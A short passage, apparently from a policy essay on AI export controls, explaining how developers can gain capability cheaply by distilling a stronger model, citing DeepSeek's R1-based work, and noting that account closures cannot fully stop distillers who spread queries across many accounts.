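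Finally, a client can gain some abilities with very few chips by copying a stronger model. In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers to many questions and trains a weaker model to imitate them. DeepSeek demonstrated this in January 2025 by using about 800,000 examples, most of them written with its R1 model, to improve several much smaller models. The small models became much better at mathematics and programming, and the work took far less computing power than training a comparable model from scratch. A developer can do the same with a foreign company's model if it can collect enough answers. The patron can ask its companies to limit or close suspicious accounts, a penalty it can also apply by degrees. But a distiller can spread its questions over thousands of accounts that look like those of ordinary customers, and it keeps the answers it has collected even after the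 company closes the accounts.
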